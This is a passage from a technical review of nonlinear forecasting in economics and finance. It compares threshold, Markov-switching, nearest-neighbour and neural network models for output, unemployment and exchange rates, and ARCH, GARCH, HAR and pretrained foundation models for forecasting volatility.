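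A single root is also only a rough summary of a model with several lags. Krolzig simulated 1,000 series from Hamilton's four-lag model, and the error spreads in his charts imply a larger gain than the formula does. One quarter ahead, the true model's MSFE was about 10% below that of a linear autoregression, which is the most that the right kind of regimes could gain. An estimated Markov-switching model's MSFE was about 4% below the linear model's, while an estimated threshold model's was about 6% above it. The threshold result supports the specificity argument, since a model with the wrong kind of regimes forecast worse than one with no regimes.

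### The cost of misjudging the regime

The formula weights the regimes by their probabilities. A forecaster who instead picks the more likely regime can do worse than a simple benchmark, as in the earlier exchange rate example. Dacco and Satchell found that a small rate of misclassification is enough to cause this, and the output example above shows how small that rate can be.

If growth is constant within each regime and the two rates differ by g, always forecasting the overall average adds π(1 − π)g², or 0.16g², to the MSFE. Forecasting one regime's growth rate instead adds a squared error of g² whenever the regime is wrong, so it beats the overall average only if the forecaster is wrong about next quarter's regime less than 16% of the time.

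A forecaster who always knew the current regime and assumed it would continue would be wrong in 7% of expansion quarters and 28% of recession quarters, or 11% overall. Misjudging the current regime in just 6% of quarters raises the overall error rate to 16% and eliminates the gain.

Dacco and Satchell also concluded that mean squared error is unsuitable for judging nonlinear forecasts. But weighting the regimes by their probabilities avoids the loss of accuracy even when forecasts are still judged by mean squared error.

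### Too few recessions to confirm the gains

Tong's view that predictability depends on where the series is fits the results for output and unemployment, since the gains came mainly in recessions.

In *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015), Boot and Pick similarly noted that most studies tested these models on the Great Moderation, the period of stable growth from the mid-1980s to 2007. In a symmetric model with three regimes, the linear model is best in the middle regime because moves up and down are equally likely and cancel out in the forecast. A test period mostly in that regime can't show much gain, even if the Markov-switching model is right.

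A gain confined to recessions is hard to establish because it rests on very few forecasts. A ten-year test period has about nine quarters in a regime that occurs 22% of the time. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, as assumed earlier for the sunspot forecasts, the ratio of their MSFEs over nine forecasts has a standard error of about 29%, about twice Tiao and Tsay's 15% gain. For 15% to equal two standard errors, a researcher would need about 135 forecasts from the rarer regime, or about 150 years of quarterly data. Even this is optimistic, because quarters in the same recession share a cause and are not independent tests.

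Rare regimes also affect estimation. Bradley and Jansen (2011) warn in *Forecasting Asset Prices Using Nonlinear Models* that a nonlinear model may overfit a few unusual periods with large effects. A model can fit three or four past recessions closely and still forecast the next one poorly.

Forecasters can benefit from a model's greater accuracy in recessions only if they also recognise a recession in time. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose committee dates US recessions, did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Studies that group forecasts by official recession dates therefore use information that forecasters didn't have at the time.

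A threshold model avoids this delay because past growth determines the regime, but statistical agencies revise growth figures. Potter gives the case of a first estimate just below the threshold that is later revised to just above it. In the earlier threshold model of output growth, the forecast is 0.4 + 0.2yₜ₋₁ when last quarter's growth was below zero and 0.2 + 0.6yₜ₋₁ when it was above. After growth of −0.1%, the forecast is 0.38%. An upward revision to +0.1% lowers the forecast to 0.26%. A smooth transition model avoids the sudden jump, but the forecaster has to estimate how gradual the transition is.

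One alternative is to predict the regime from other data. Clements and colleagues describe Markov-switching models in which the probability of a switch depends on leading indicators. Any improvement then comes at least partly from the indicators, which a linear model could also use.

### The recessions of 2008 and 2020

The financial crisis provided the large movements that earlier test periods lacked. Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2017), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in Times of Crises*, forecast a range of monthly US series from 1990 to 2015. The Markov-switching autoregression often did worse than linear models. Their own method, which assumes no regimes, did better:

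1. Fit a linear model and make a forecast.
2. Search the past for stretches of months that most resemble the latest ones.
3. Find the linear model's average error just after those stretches, and add it to the current forecast.

If the linear forecasts were 0.5 points too high after similar months in the past, the method lowers the current forecast by 0.5 points. No linear model was significantly more accurate than this method one month ahead for any series. The method's gains were substantial in the 2008–09 recession, especially for employment, industrial production and personal income. Most of the months it matched to that recession came from the recessions of the early 1980s, with a few from 1975.

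This is some of the better evidence for the specificity argument in macroeconomic data, since the flexible method succeeded where a model with fixed regimes often failed. But the largest gains again came from one recession. When Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong added house prices, their forecasts were significantly better than linear ones for 60% of the series, but they chose that variable after a crisis that began in housing.

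Xiao and colleagues revisited the unemployment rate using monthly data from 1959 to 2019. Their threshold model has six lags in each regime and switches according to whether unemployment rose by more than 0.1 percentage points three months earlier. Over the whole period, its squared errors summed to 19.50, compared with 18.65 for a linear model with seasonal and moving-average terms. The threshold model fitted worse even on the data used to estimate it, despite having twice as many coefficients.

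Both models can be tested on the 2020 recession, which began after their data ended. In April 2020, pandemic closures raised unemployment from 4.4% to 14.8%. The table shows one-month-ahead forecasts calculated from the published coefficients and revised unemployment figures, without the linear model's small seasonal terms. All changes are in percentage points.

| Month in 2020 | Actual change | Threshold forecast | Linear forecast |
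|---|---|---|---|
| April | +10.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| May | −1.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| June | −2.2 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| July | −0.8 | +1.4 | +1.6 |

Neither model predicted the April 2020 jump in unemployment, and in June and July both predicted further rises while unemployment was falling. The threshold forecasts were slightly better from May to July, but the two models' forecasts were much closer to each other than to actual unemployment. The squared error for April alone is about 108. At the models' usual accuracy, the squared errors for the previous 30 years would add up to only about 9, so any average that includes April 2020 is almost useless for judging accuracy in the other months.

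More up-to-date data would have helped much more than a second regime. Xiao and colleagues also fitted a linear model that includes new claims for unemployment benefits, in which an extra million weekly claims raises the next month's forecast by about 2 points. Weekly claims averaged more than 2 million in March 2020, about ten times the usual number, so the April forecast would have risen by roughly 4 points.

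## Exchange rates forecast with and without an assumed functional form

Statistical tests routinely reject linearity for exchange rates, and researchers have tried to forecast them with both threshold models and methods that assume no functional form. Comparing the two is a direct test of the specificity argument. If threshold models failed because their form was wrong, the methods that assume no form should have done clearly better, but in most studies neither approach reliably beat a random walk.

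The random walk became the standard benchmark after Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found in 1983 that it often forecast exchange rates better than more elaborate economic models. It is hard to beat partly because traders act on any change they can predict. If they expected the yen to rise by 2% next week, they would buy it now, and most of the rise would happen immediately.

### Nearest-neighbour forecasts of ten dollar rates

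Diebold and Nason (1989), in *Nonparametric exchange rate prediction?*, avoided having to choose a form. They forecast ten major dollar exchange rates, using weekly data from the period of floating rates after 1973. They used locally weighted regression, the nearest-neighbour method that Clements and Smith later tried on simulated series. With two lags, it works as follows:

1. Describe the present by the latest two changes, say +1% last week and −0.5% the week before.
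2. Measure the straight-line distance from this pair to every earlier pair of consecutive changes. A past pair of +0.7% and −0.1% is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 points away.
3. Keep a chosen number of the nearest pairs, and divide each distance by the largest one kept. This gives a number u between 0 and 1.
4. Give each pair a weight of (1 − u³)³. The weight is 0.67 for u = 0.5 but only 0.02 for u = 0.9.
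5. Using these weights, regress the change that followed each pair on the two changes in the pair.
6. Put the present pair into the regression to get the forecast, and start again the next week.

The method's coefficients can differ from one forecast to the next, so it can approximate a threshold, a gradual transition or almost any other relationship between the next change and the chosen lags. Clements and Smith report that Diebold and Nason found no improvement on a simple random walk.

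Past exchange rates might be the wrong inputs, so Meese and Andrew Rose (1991) added nonlinear terms to structural models, which explain exchange rates by economic variables such as interest rates. They tried methods with and without an assumed functional form, and neither kind improved the forecasts significantly.

### What the nearest-neighbour result rules out

Diebold and Nason considered four explanations: nonlinearity only in the variance, outliers or breaks, an effect too weak to matter, and the wrong type of model. The last is the specificity argument. The nearest-neighbour result counts against it because locally weighted regression does not depend on choosing the right form. The result cannot distinguish between the other three, since a flexible method would also gain little or nothing under each of them. For example, a single devaluation can make a linear series look nonlinear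 without helping anyone predict the next devaluation.

The method's weakness is that it needs a lot of data, especially with several lags. Suppose a forecaster keeps the nearest 10% of past weeks, the changes are independent and normally distributed, and the latest changes were close to average. With one lag, all the neighbours are within 0.13 standard deviations of the present. That limit grows to 0.76 with three lags and 1.27 with five. Neighbours that far away may belong to a different regime.

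Estimation error is a problem even with one lag. Fifteen years of weekly data contain about 780 observations, so the nearest 10% are 78 weeks, which, because they are weighted unequally, are equivalent to only about 55 equally weighted ones. The variance of the forecast's estimation error is therefore about 1/55 of the shock variance, which raises the MSFE by 1.8%. That would remove nearly half of a potential gain of 4%, the gain found in simulations from a threshold model of the yen. Diebold and Nason's result is therefore good evidence against a large nonlinear effect of the last few changes, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

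### Flexible models of monthly rates

Medeiros, Veiga and Pedreira (2001), in *Modelling Exchange Rates*, checked how long the nonlinearity lasts. They tested 14 monthly dollar rates from the early 1970s to July 2000 and rejected linearity for ten. For those ten, they compared a random walk and a linear autoregression with two flexible models, a neural network and a smooth transition model in which a neural network sets the weights on past changes. Threshold and ordinary smooth transition models are special cases of the latter.

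The last 56 months were the test period. In one-month-ahead forecasts, the linear autoregression had the lowest RMSFE for five currencies, the random walk and the neural network for two each, and the flexible smooth transition model for one. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The smooth transition model significantly beat the autoregression for only one currency, the Sri Lankan rupee, and the neural network did so for none.

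When Medeiros and colleagues repeated the linearity test on moving windows of 100 months, they found significant nonlinearity mostly in a few windows near the beginning or end of each series. This fits Diebold and Nason's explanation, that outliers or breaks were responsible, better than the explanation that forecasters used the wrong model. Most of the neural networks were also almost linear. The estimation method penalised large weights, and the data apparently had too little curvature to outweigh the penalty.

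The rupee was the exception, with nonlinearity throughout the sample. In the estimation period, the neural network, with ten lags and 12 hidden units, had errors with a standard deviation of 0.5%, compared with 1.5% for the smooth transition model and 1.8% for the autoregression. But the smooth transition model forecast significantly better than the more flexible network, which had evidently fitted a good deal of noise.

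Travis Berge of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City tried boosting, which builds a forecast by adding up many simple models. The method could not beat a random walk at short horizons but did at longer ones, and this held across currencies and scoring methods. Tests on weekly or monthly changes may therefore miss some predictability.

### Threshold models and central bank intervention

Exchange rates might have thresholds because central banks may intervene only after a currency has moved a long way. In 1993, Kräger and Kugler fitted three-regime models to weekly changes in five currencies against the dollar. They based the models on a theory of the managed floating of the 1980s, in which the authorities react to large movements but not in a fully predictable way. For the French franc, the lira, the yen and the Swiss franc, the forecast after a small change is a weighted sum of the last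 three changes, while after a large rise or fall it is a constant.

Kräger and Kugler judged the models by how well they fitted the data and did not test their forecasts. In Clements and Smith's simulations of the lira and yen models, the forecasting gains came mostly after small changes. The shocks are larger in the two outer regimes, so the regimes differ partly in variance.

Studies use different triggers for switching between regimes. In Peel and Speight's 1994 model of the sterling–dollar rate between the wars, the regime depends on the change three weeks earlier. A fall in the dollar of more than 0.40% leads to an expected rise of 0.15%. In the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), governments agreed to keep their currencies within set bands, so the level of the rate should matter more than its latest change.

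Chappell, Padmore, Mistry and Ellis (1996) tested this idea on daily ERM rates. They expected a random walk to work well inside the band but less well near its limits. They fitted threshold models to several rates from May 1990 to January 1992 and forecast the following ten weeks. The threshold model did better only for the French franc against the mark. Its threshold seems to correspond to about 3.41 francs per mark, just below the ceiling of 3.43.

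The figures that Clements and Smith quote imply that, for that rate, the threshold model's MSFE was below the random walk's by 2% one day ahead, 15% two days ahead, about 33% five days ahead and 78% ten days ahead. But the test period had only about 50 trading days, or five separate ten-day periods. In simulations from the same model, forecasts using its true coefficients had an average ten-day gain of only 10%, or 38% when made above the threshold. So even if the model was exactly right, most of the 78% was probably luck. Choosing the one successful rate out of several also makes a lucky result more likely.

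This is still some of the better evidence for a threshold in an exchange rate, because the ERM's narrow bands gave a known reason for one. Relying on those bands also limits the model's usefulness, since governments widened them to 15% either side of the central rate in August 1993. Sri Lanka's central bank also managed the rupee during the period Medeiros and colleagues studied, so both clear successes involve currencies whose movements the authorities restricted.

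A Markov-switching model does not require the forecaster to specify what triggers a change of regime. Engel (1994) fitted one to 18 quarterly exchange rates in *Can the Markov switching model forecast exchange rates?* The model fitted many of them well, but its MSFE was no lower than that of a random walk or the forward rate, the price agreed today for currency delivered later. There was some evidence that it predicted the direction of change better. A model can predict the direction correctly more often and still gain little in MSFE if the changes it predicts are small compared with the shocks.

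### Forecasts grouped by regime

With daily data, researchers can make enough forecasts to score their accuracy in each regime separately. In *The Performance of SETAR Models*, Boero and Marrocu (2003) studied the euro's effective exchange rate, an average of its value against the currencies of the euro area's trading partners. They fitted two- and three-regime threshold models to about 2,400 daily changes from the 1990s. They made 638 forecasts at each horizon from one to five days, re-estimating the coefficients every day.

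Their benchmarks were a linear autoregression and a GARCH model whose mean depended on the previous change. They did not include a random walk, so their results show whether thresholds improve on these two models but not whether the changes were predictable.

The threshold models did better relative to the linear autoregression when Boero and Marrocu scored each regime separately, especially in the upper regime of the two-regime model. Most differences in MSFE between the threshold models and the GARCH model were insignificant. A related paper, *The Performance of SETAR models by Regime*, reports the improvement in the regimes with fewer observations, as Tiao and Tsay had found for US output.

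Boero and Marrocu also tested density forecasts, which give a probability for every possible outcome. For each day, they calculated the probability that the model had given to a change at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and be independent from day to day. Too many near 0 and 1 would mean that the forecasts understated the risk of large changes.

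In the published version, Boero and Marrocu (2004) found that GARCH captured the distribution better overall, though the threshold models again did better in particular regimes. Much of the nonlinearity in this series therefore seems to be in the variance, which is one of Diebold and Nason's four explanations. Their later study of the yen and the pound, *Evaluating non-linear models on point and interval forecasts* (2005), found that linear models gave better point forecasts on average, though nonlinear models gave some gains in particular sub-samples.

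### A neural network for the BRIC currencies

Besher, Panja and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They forecast the dollar rates of the Brazilian, Russian, Indian and Chinese currencies with a model called NARFIMA, which combines two models:

1. A linear model with long memory, in which the effects of shocks fade very slowly, forecasts the exchange rate from its own past and five other variables, including oil price growth and US monetary policy uncertainty.
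2. A small neural network then makes a new forecast from past exchange rates, the linear model's past errors and the same five variables.

The benchmarks included a random walk, a threshold model and GARCH. Four currencies and six horizons, from one to 48 months, give 24 comparisons. The table counts how often each model had a lower RMSFE than the random walk.

| Model | Uses the five other variables? | Better than the random walk, out of 24 |
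|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | No | 7 |
| GARCH | No | 8 |
| Threshold model | No | 11 |
| Linear ARIMA | Yes | 12 |
| Neural network alone | Yes | 5 |
| NARFIMA | Yes | 23 |

The threshold model did no better than the random walk overall. The neural network used on its own did worse, even though it assumes no specific form and had more information. If NARFIMA's advantage is real, flexibility alone does not explain it. For Brazil, GARCH's RMSFE was within 4% of the random walk's at every horizon.

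NARFIMA's results are less certain than 23 out of 24 suggests. Each horizon has only one forecast origin per currency, and all the test periods end in October 2023, so the longer periods contain the shorter ones. In the one-month test, which covers only October 2023, NARFIMA's error was below 0.05% for all four currencies, while the random walk missed the rouble by 4.5%. An improvement of that size would be extraordinary if it lasted, but one month is too short to tell.

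Besher and colleagues also compared the models' average ranks and found that the random walk was not significantly worse than NARFIMA. A separate test based on squared errors rejected the random walk for all four currencies. Forecasts several years ahead need future values of the five other variables. If the study used recorded values rather than forecasts of these variables, NARFIMA's forecasts used information that a forecaster would not have had.

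The random walk benchmark was also weaker than it could have been. The data are monthly averages of daily rates, so the benchmark forecast was last month's average, although a forecaster would know the rate on the last day of that month. If daily rates follow a random walk and a month has 21 trading days, using that last daily rate instead would lower the one-month MSFE by about 46%.

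## ARCH models: forecasts of the variance, not of the level

ARCH models leave forecasts of the next value almost unchanged, so studies that evaluate them on those forecasts find little gain. The models are much better at forecasting the variance. Over one year of daily changes in the mark–dollar rate, a simple GARCH model accounted for almost half of the movement in the variance. Regressions that use intraday prices now forecast the variance even better, and neural networks have improved little on those regressions.

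### The first ARCH model: UK inflation

The economist Stephen McNees had found that large forecast errors tend to cluster. In *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation* (1982), Engle proposed a model whose forecast intervals widen in such periods. He started from a bilinear model in which each value is the previous value multiplied by the current shock, yₜ = εₜ yₜ₋₁. The variance of each value then depends on the value before it, but the long-run variance is either zero or infinite. Adding a constant to the variance equation avoids this problem and gives the ARCH model.

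Most people now associate ARCH with financial markets. But according to *Modelling UK inflation uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper from 1995, the first applications of both ARCH and GARCH were to quarterly inflation. Engle's equation explained UK consumer price inflation from 1958 to 1977 by its values one, four and five quarters earlier and by the gap between prices and wages. To test for ARCH, he regressed the squared residuals on their own past values. One lag was not significant, but four lags together were highly significant. He therefore used this variance equation:

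hₜ = α₀ + α₁(0.4 ε²ₜ₋₁ + 0.3 ε²ₜ₋₂ + 0.2 ε²ₜ₋₃ + 0.1 ε²ₜ₋₄)

Here hₜ is the conditional variance. Engle fixed the four weights in advance because he suspected that estimating them freely would violate the model's constraints, such as the requirement that no coefficient be negative.

The standard deviation of the forecast error rose from about 0.6% in the late 1960s to 1.5% after 1973, which would have widened a 95% interval from about 1.3 points either side of the forecast to about 3 points. With a constant variance, five residuals were more than two standard deviations from zero, all between early 1974 and mid-1976. With ARCH there were three, much more spread out over time. The expected number was 3.5, so the constant-variance model had roughly the right number of large errors but did not show when they were likely.

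All these figures come from the data used for estimation, and Engle did not test forecasts of later quarters. He also warned that an apparent ARCH effect may come from an omitted variable or a structural change, in which case finding the cause would be better than modelling the variance.

### GARCH(1,1)

Tim Bollerslev's GARCH model of 1986 made fixed weights unnecessary by adding the previous variance to the equation. The most common version, GARCH(1,1), is:

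σₜ² = ω + α ε²ₜ₋₁ + β σ²ₜ₋₁

Repeatedly substituting the variance equation for σ²ₜ₋₁ shows that the variance depends on all past shocks, with weights α, αβ, αβ² and so on, so three coefficients can describe dependence on shocks very far in the past.

For daily financial data, typical values are α = 0.05 and β = 0.93. With ω = 0.02, the average variance is 0.02/(1 − 0.05 − 0.93) = 1. If today's variance is 1 and today's shock is 3, tomorrow's variance is 0.02 + 0.05 × 9 + 0.93 = 1.40. The expected gap between the variance and its average is then multiplied by α + β = 0.98 each day, so it takes about 34 days to halve. In the simple ARCH model used earlier for output growth, σₜ² = 0.5 + 0.5 ε²ₜ₋₁, the expected gap halves every period.

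### The same point forecast with a different interval

An ARCH shock is the product of the conditional standard deviation, which the forecaster knows, and a random number with mean zero. Its expected value is therefore zero whether the variance is high or low. The table uses the earlier model of output growth, yₜ = 0.2 + 0.6 yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with that simple ARCH variance. It shows the forecast after a quarter of 1.5% growth, both when that growth was expected and when it was a large surprise. The last column shows how often the outcome would fall outside a 95% interval based on the average variance of 1.

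| Latest shock | Forecast | Conditional variance | 95% interval | Outcomes outside the constant-variance interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.5 | −0.29% to 2.49% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 5 | −3.28% to 5.48% | 38% |

A forecaster who ignored ARCH would make forecast intervals far too wide after a quiet quarter and far too narrow after a large shock. Ignoring ARCH would not change the MSFE, though, because the MSFE depends only on the central forecast.

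This assumes that the forecaster knows the coefficients. When they are estimated, ARCH can change the central forecast, because maximum likelihood gives less weight to periods of high variance. In the inflation equation, this lowered the coefficient on the previous quarter's inflation from 0.33 to 0.16. Engle expected the new equation to forecast better, since inflation had become modest again by the end of his sample and the old estimates relied heavily on the turbulent mid-1970s.

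The likely gain is small, however. The least-squares standard errors were mostly 15% to 25% larger than those from maximum likelihood. Under the earlier rule, each estimated coefficient raises the MSFE by about 1/n of the shock variance, so five coefficients estimated from 77 quarters add about 6.5%. The more precise estimates would reduce that by about 2 percentage points. In theory, the gain in precision grows without limit as the ARCH coefficient approaches 1.

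The variance can also appear in the equation for the level. In the GARCH-in-mean model, which Engle, David Lilien and Russell Robins proposed in 1987, the expected return on an asset rises with its variance because investors want compensation for risk. Suppose the expected daily return, in percent, is 0.1 times the variance, and the variance follows the GARCH(1,1) example with normal shocks. The average return is then 0.1% a day, or about 25% a year, much more than shares have historically earned. But allowing the expected return to vary would lower the MSFE by only about 0.1%, because it moves very little compared with the daily shocks.

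### Why early tests of variance forecasts looked so poor

If the nonlinearity in exchange rates is only in the variance, as Diebold and Nason thought possible, any gain should appear in forecasts of the variance. Early tests were discouraging. Researchers cannot observe the variance directly, so they compared forecasts with squared returns (a return is the percentage change in a price). They calculated R², the share of the variation in squared returns that the forecasts explained.

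*Answering the Skeptics* (Andersen and Bollerslev, 1998) lists many such results. R² was 3.9% for weekly returns on the S&P 100 share index, 2.4% for daily returns on the mark–dollar rate, and between 0.1% and 4.5% for five weekly dollar exchange rates. Many researchers concluded that the models had little practical use.

The squared return, against which variance forecasts were judged, is a noisy measure of the variance. When the true variance is 1, a normally distributed return has an expected square of 1, but the square is below 0.2 on about a third of days and above 3.8 on one in 20. Even a perfect variance forecast would look poor by this test.

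For GARCH(1,1), the highest R² that a correct model can reach follows in four steps:

1. Let vₜ = rₜ² − σₜ² be the unpredictable part of the squared return.
2. Put rₜ² = σₜ² + vₜ into the GARCH equation. The gap between the variance and its average then follows a linear autoregression with a slope of α + β and shocks of αvₜ.
3. The variance of σₜ² is therefore α² var(v)/(1 − (α + β)²).
4. Divide this by the total variance of rₜ², which is var(σ²) + var(v).

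The result is:

R² = α²/(1 − β² − 2αβ)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.93, the R² is 0.0025/0.0421, or about 6%. With normal shocks, the R² of a GARCH(1,1) model, where it exists, cannot exceed one third. A forecaster should therefore expect an R² of a few percent even if the model is exactly right.

### Measuring the variance with five-minute returns

Andersen and Bollerslev measured daily variance more accurately by summing the squared returns over short intervals within the day, a measure now known as realized variance. If the true variance is constant during the day and returns are normal, the error of a single squared daily return has a standard deviation of 141% of the true variance. Summing 288 squared five-minute returns reduces this to about 8%.

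They estimated GARCH(1,1) models for the mark and yen rates against the dollar on daily returns from October 1987 to September 1992, then forecast the variance on each of the next 260 trading days. The table shows R² for different measures of the actual variance. The "expected" columns come from simulations in which the estimated model was essentially correct.

| Returns used to measure the variance | Mark, expected | Mark, actual | Yen, expected | Yen, actual |
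|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6.3% | 4.7% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| Eight-hour | 15.1% | 13.3% | 19.8% | 9.5% |
| Hourly | 38.3% | 33.1% | 41.9% | 23.7% |
| Five-minute | 48.3% | 47.9% | 48.8% | 39.2% |

Every row uses the same forecasts, and only the measure of the outcome changes. For the mark, the results are close to what a correct model would achieve. Leaving out the two days with the largest yen variances raises the yen's R² from 39.2% to 45.6%. Even a perfect measure would give only 49.5%, because the variance also changes in ways that previous days' returns cannot predict.

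These gains are far larger than those of bilinear and threshold models for economic series. Judging ARCH by its forecasts of the level therefore misses almost all of its value, and judging it by squared returns misses most of it. But R² compares the forecasts only with a constant variance and does not penalise forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. The test also covered only one year and two exchange rates, and included no competing models.

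### A comparison of 330 models

By the late 1990s there were many competing versions of ARCH. Hansen and Lunde (2001), in *A Comparison of Volatility Models*, asked whether any of them forecast better than GARCH(1,1). They combined 55 variance equations with three equations for the average return and two distributions for the shocks, which gave 330 models. They estimated these on daily returns for the mark–dollar rate and IBM shares, and scored the forecasts against variances measured from intraday returns.

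Many of the models include a leverage effect, meaning that a fall in a share price raises future variance more than a rise of the same size. One of the simplest, GJR-GARCH, adds a term to GARCH(1,1) that applies only after negative shocks:

σₜ² = ω + α ε²ₜ₋₁ + γ ε²ₜ₋₁ (if εₜ₋₁ < 0) + β σ²ₜ₋₁

In the earlier example, tomorrow's variance was 1.40 after a shock of 3 in either direction. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.06, the variance is 1.13 after a rise of 3 and 1.67 after a fall of 3. There is less reason to expect this asymmetry in an exchange rate, since a fall in the mark is a rise in the dollar.

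With so many models, the best one may beat GARCH(1,1) by luck. If 330 equally accurate models had independent results, the best would typically appear better than the benchmark by almost three standard errors. Real models produce similar forecasts, so luck matters less, but an ordinary test would still be misleading. Hansen's test for superior predictive ability deals with this as follows:

1. Calculate each model's average advantage over the benchmark, divide it by its standard error, and record the largest result.
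2. Draw blocks of days at random from the test period to make thousands of artificial samples, after adjusting the data so that no model has a true advantage.
3. Record the largest result in each artificial sample.
4. Reject the benchmark if the actual result is larger than at least 95% of the artificial ones.

In the 2001 version, Hansen and Lunde used this test and an older one, the reality check, with seven ways of scoring errors. They clearly rejected Engle's one-lag ARCH model as a benchmark but found no reliable improvement on GARCH(1,1) for either series. Second lags were often significant in the estimation period but rarely improved the forecasts.

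The final version, published in 2005, used six scoring methods and a new set of realized variances for IBM. Again, no model beat GARCH(1,1) on the mark–dollar rate, but models with a leverage effect were clearly better on IBM shares. The reality check had too little power to distinguish good models from bad ones. The change in the IBM result shows how much such conclusions can depend on the measure of variance and the test.

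### When the leverage effect helps

A leverage term describes one specific pattern, and it improved forecasts on only one of the two series. This only partly supports the specificity argument. On the mark–dollar rate, the leverage models merely failed to improve on GARCH(1,1). They become GARCH(1,1) when γ = 0, so using one on a symmetric series adds only one coefficient, estimated from more than 1,000 returns. A threshold model of quarterly output has many more coefficients to estimate from far fewer observations.

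Kayaki and Lee (2026), in *Asymmetric Long-Memory GARCH*, give more evidence that the value of the leverage term varies between markets. They fitted GARCH(1,1) and GJR-GARCH to five share indices and Bitcoin and compared them using BIC, which penalises extra coefficients more heavily than AIC. The leverage term improved BIC by 178 points for the S&P 500, 196 for the British FTSE 100 and 135 for the German DAX, but by only 23 for Japan's Nikkei 225 and 7 for South Korea's KOSPI. It worsened BIC by 8 points for Bitcoin. These figures measure fit in the estimation period, so they overstate how much forecasts would improve.

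The exact form of the asymmetry may matter too. Kayaki and Lee's own model allows positive and negative shocks to differ both in their immediate effect and in how long that effect lasts. With this model, they did find asymmetry in Bitcoin, where positive shocks had a smaller initial effect that faded more slowly. But its forecasts were only about as accurate as those of the older models. It was significantly better than GARCH(1,1) and GJR-GARCH on the DAX, and significantly worse than EGARCH, another model with a leverage effect, on the S&P 500 and the Nikkei. No model based on daily returns was best in every market.

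### Forecasting realized variance directly

Once researchers could measure the variance well, they could also forecast it from its own past. Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues (2003), in *Modeling and Forecasting Realized Volatility*, did this with a linear autoregression for the logarithm of realized volatility, the square root of realized variance. The usual benchmark is now an even simpler linear regression, Fulvio Corsi's heterogeneous autoregressive model (HAR) of 2009:

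forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (last day) + β₂ × (average of last 5 days) + β₃ × (average of last 22 days)

The inputs are realized variances or volatilities. A version called Log-HAR uses their logarithms.

Studies often score these forecasts with QLIKE, a loss equal to V/F − ln(V/F) − 1, where V is the realized variance and F is the forecast. The loss is zero for a perfect forecast, 0.31 when the forecast is half the outcome and 0.19 when it is double. QLIKE therefore penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high.

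In *Long-memory GARCH via a two-dimensional Markov chain* (2026), an earlier study by Kayaki and Lee, HAR had the lowest QLIKE in all six markets. HAR was significantly more accurate than their long-memory GARCH model, which had a similar average loss to GARCH(1,1). In their later study, HAR again had the lowest loss for all five share indices and Bitcoin.

HAR's main advantage is probably its data. The GARCH models used one return per day, while HAR used realized variances calculated from one-minute or five-minute returns. A GARCH model has to give each squared return a small weight, often 0.05 to 0.10, because most of the movement in squared returns is noise. HAR can respond faster because its inputs are more accurate. It is also estimated on realized variance, the same quantity used to score the forecasts.

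HAR is linear in past realized variance, much as GARCH(1,1) is linear in past squared returns. Both models are useful because they use a simple linear rule to forecast the size of movements, which is predictable, rather than their direction.

In *Volatility Forecasts with Market Trends* (2026), adding medium-term price trends moderately improved one-day forecasts from GARCH(1,1), GJR-GARCH and HAR. The gains were highly significant, but the out-of-sample R² values were still only 10% to 13%. These values can be compared with the 48% for the mark only if both studies measured the actual variance equally well.

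### Neural networks compared with HAR

Flexible methods have given uneven gains over HAR, although they should clearly beat it if its linear form is too restrictive. In *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026), a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had errors 8% below those of HAR. The errors of eight versions of a neural network ranged from 7% below HAR's to 20% above. Taking logarithms achieved most of the flexible methods' improvement, as Log-HAR was 6% better than HAR. Compared directly with Log-HAR, the random forest was only about 1% better and the best network was no better.

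*Do Econophysics-Inspired Inputs Improve Neural Covariance Forecasting?* (2026) reported a similar result for shares in the Dow Jones index. It compared forecasts of variances and of covariances, which measure how shares move together. A simple historical estimate had a loss of 0.492, HAR 0.324 and the best neural network 0.319. The difference between the two main networks and HAR was not statistically significant. HAR did better than one of those networks on a second measure, based on squared errors.

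*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) also describes mixed results in its review of earlier work. A 2024 study found that no machine learning method consistently beat HAR, especially at longer horizons. Deep networks did significantly better in studies that gave them additional information, such as economic variables or records of buy and sell orders. As with exchange rates, the value of a flexible form is hard to separate from the value of more data.

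### Pretrained forecasting models

Developers train some large networks on many unrelated series, such as weather, energy use and retail sales, so that the networks can forecast a new series without further training. *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2025) tested one of these networks, Google's TimesFM. It was a reasonable baseline as released, but it needed further training on financial data to learn volatility patterns well.

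*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) made a much broader comparison, testing nine pretrained models and eight statistical ones on 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts, with data up to January 2026. The statistical models were re-estimated every day on the previous 1,000 days, while the pretrained models received no training on volatility data. The table shows the average ratio of each model's QLIKE to that of Log-HAR, so a number below 1 means a more accurate forecast than Log-HAR's.

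| Model | Type | One day ahead | One week ahead | One month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | Linear regression | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Multiplicative error model | GARCH-type equation for realized volatility | 1.016 | 1.043 | 1.134 |
| Tiny Time Mixers | Pretrained, under 1 million parameters | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Pretrained, 200 million parameters | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
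| Sundial | Pretrained, 128 million parameters | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Lag-Llama | Pretrained, 2.5 million parameters | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

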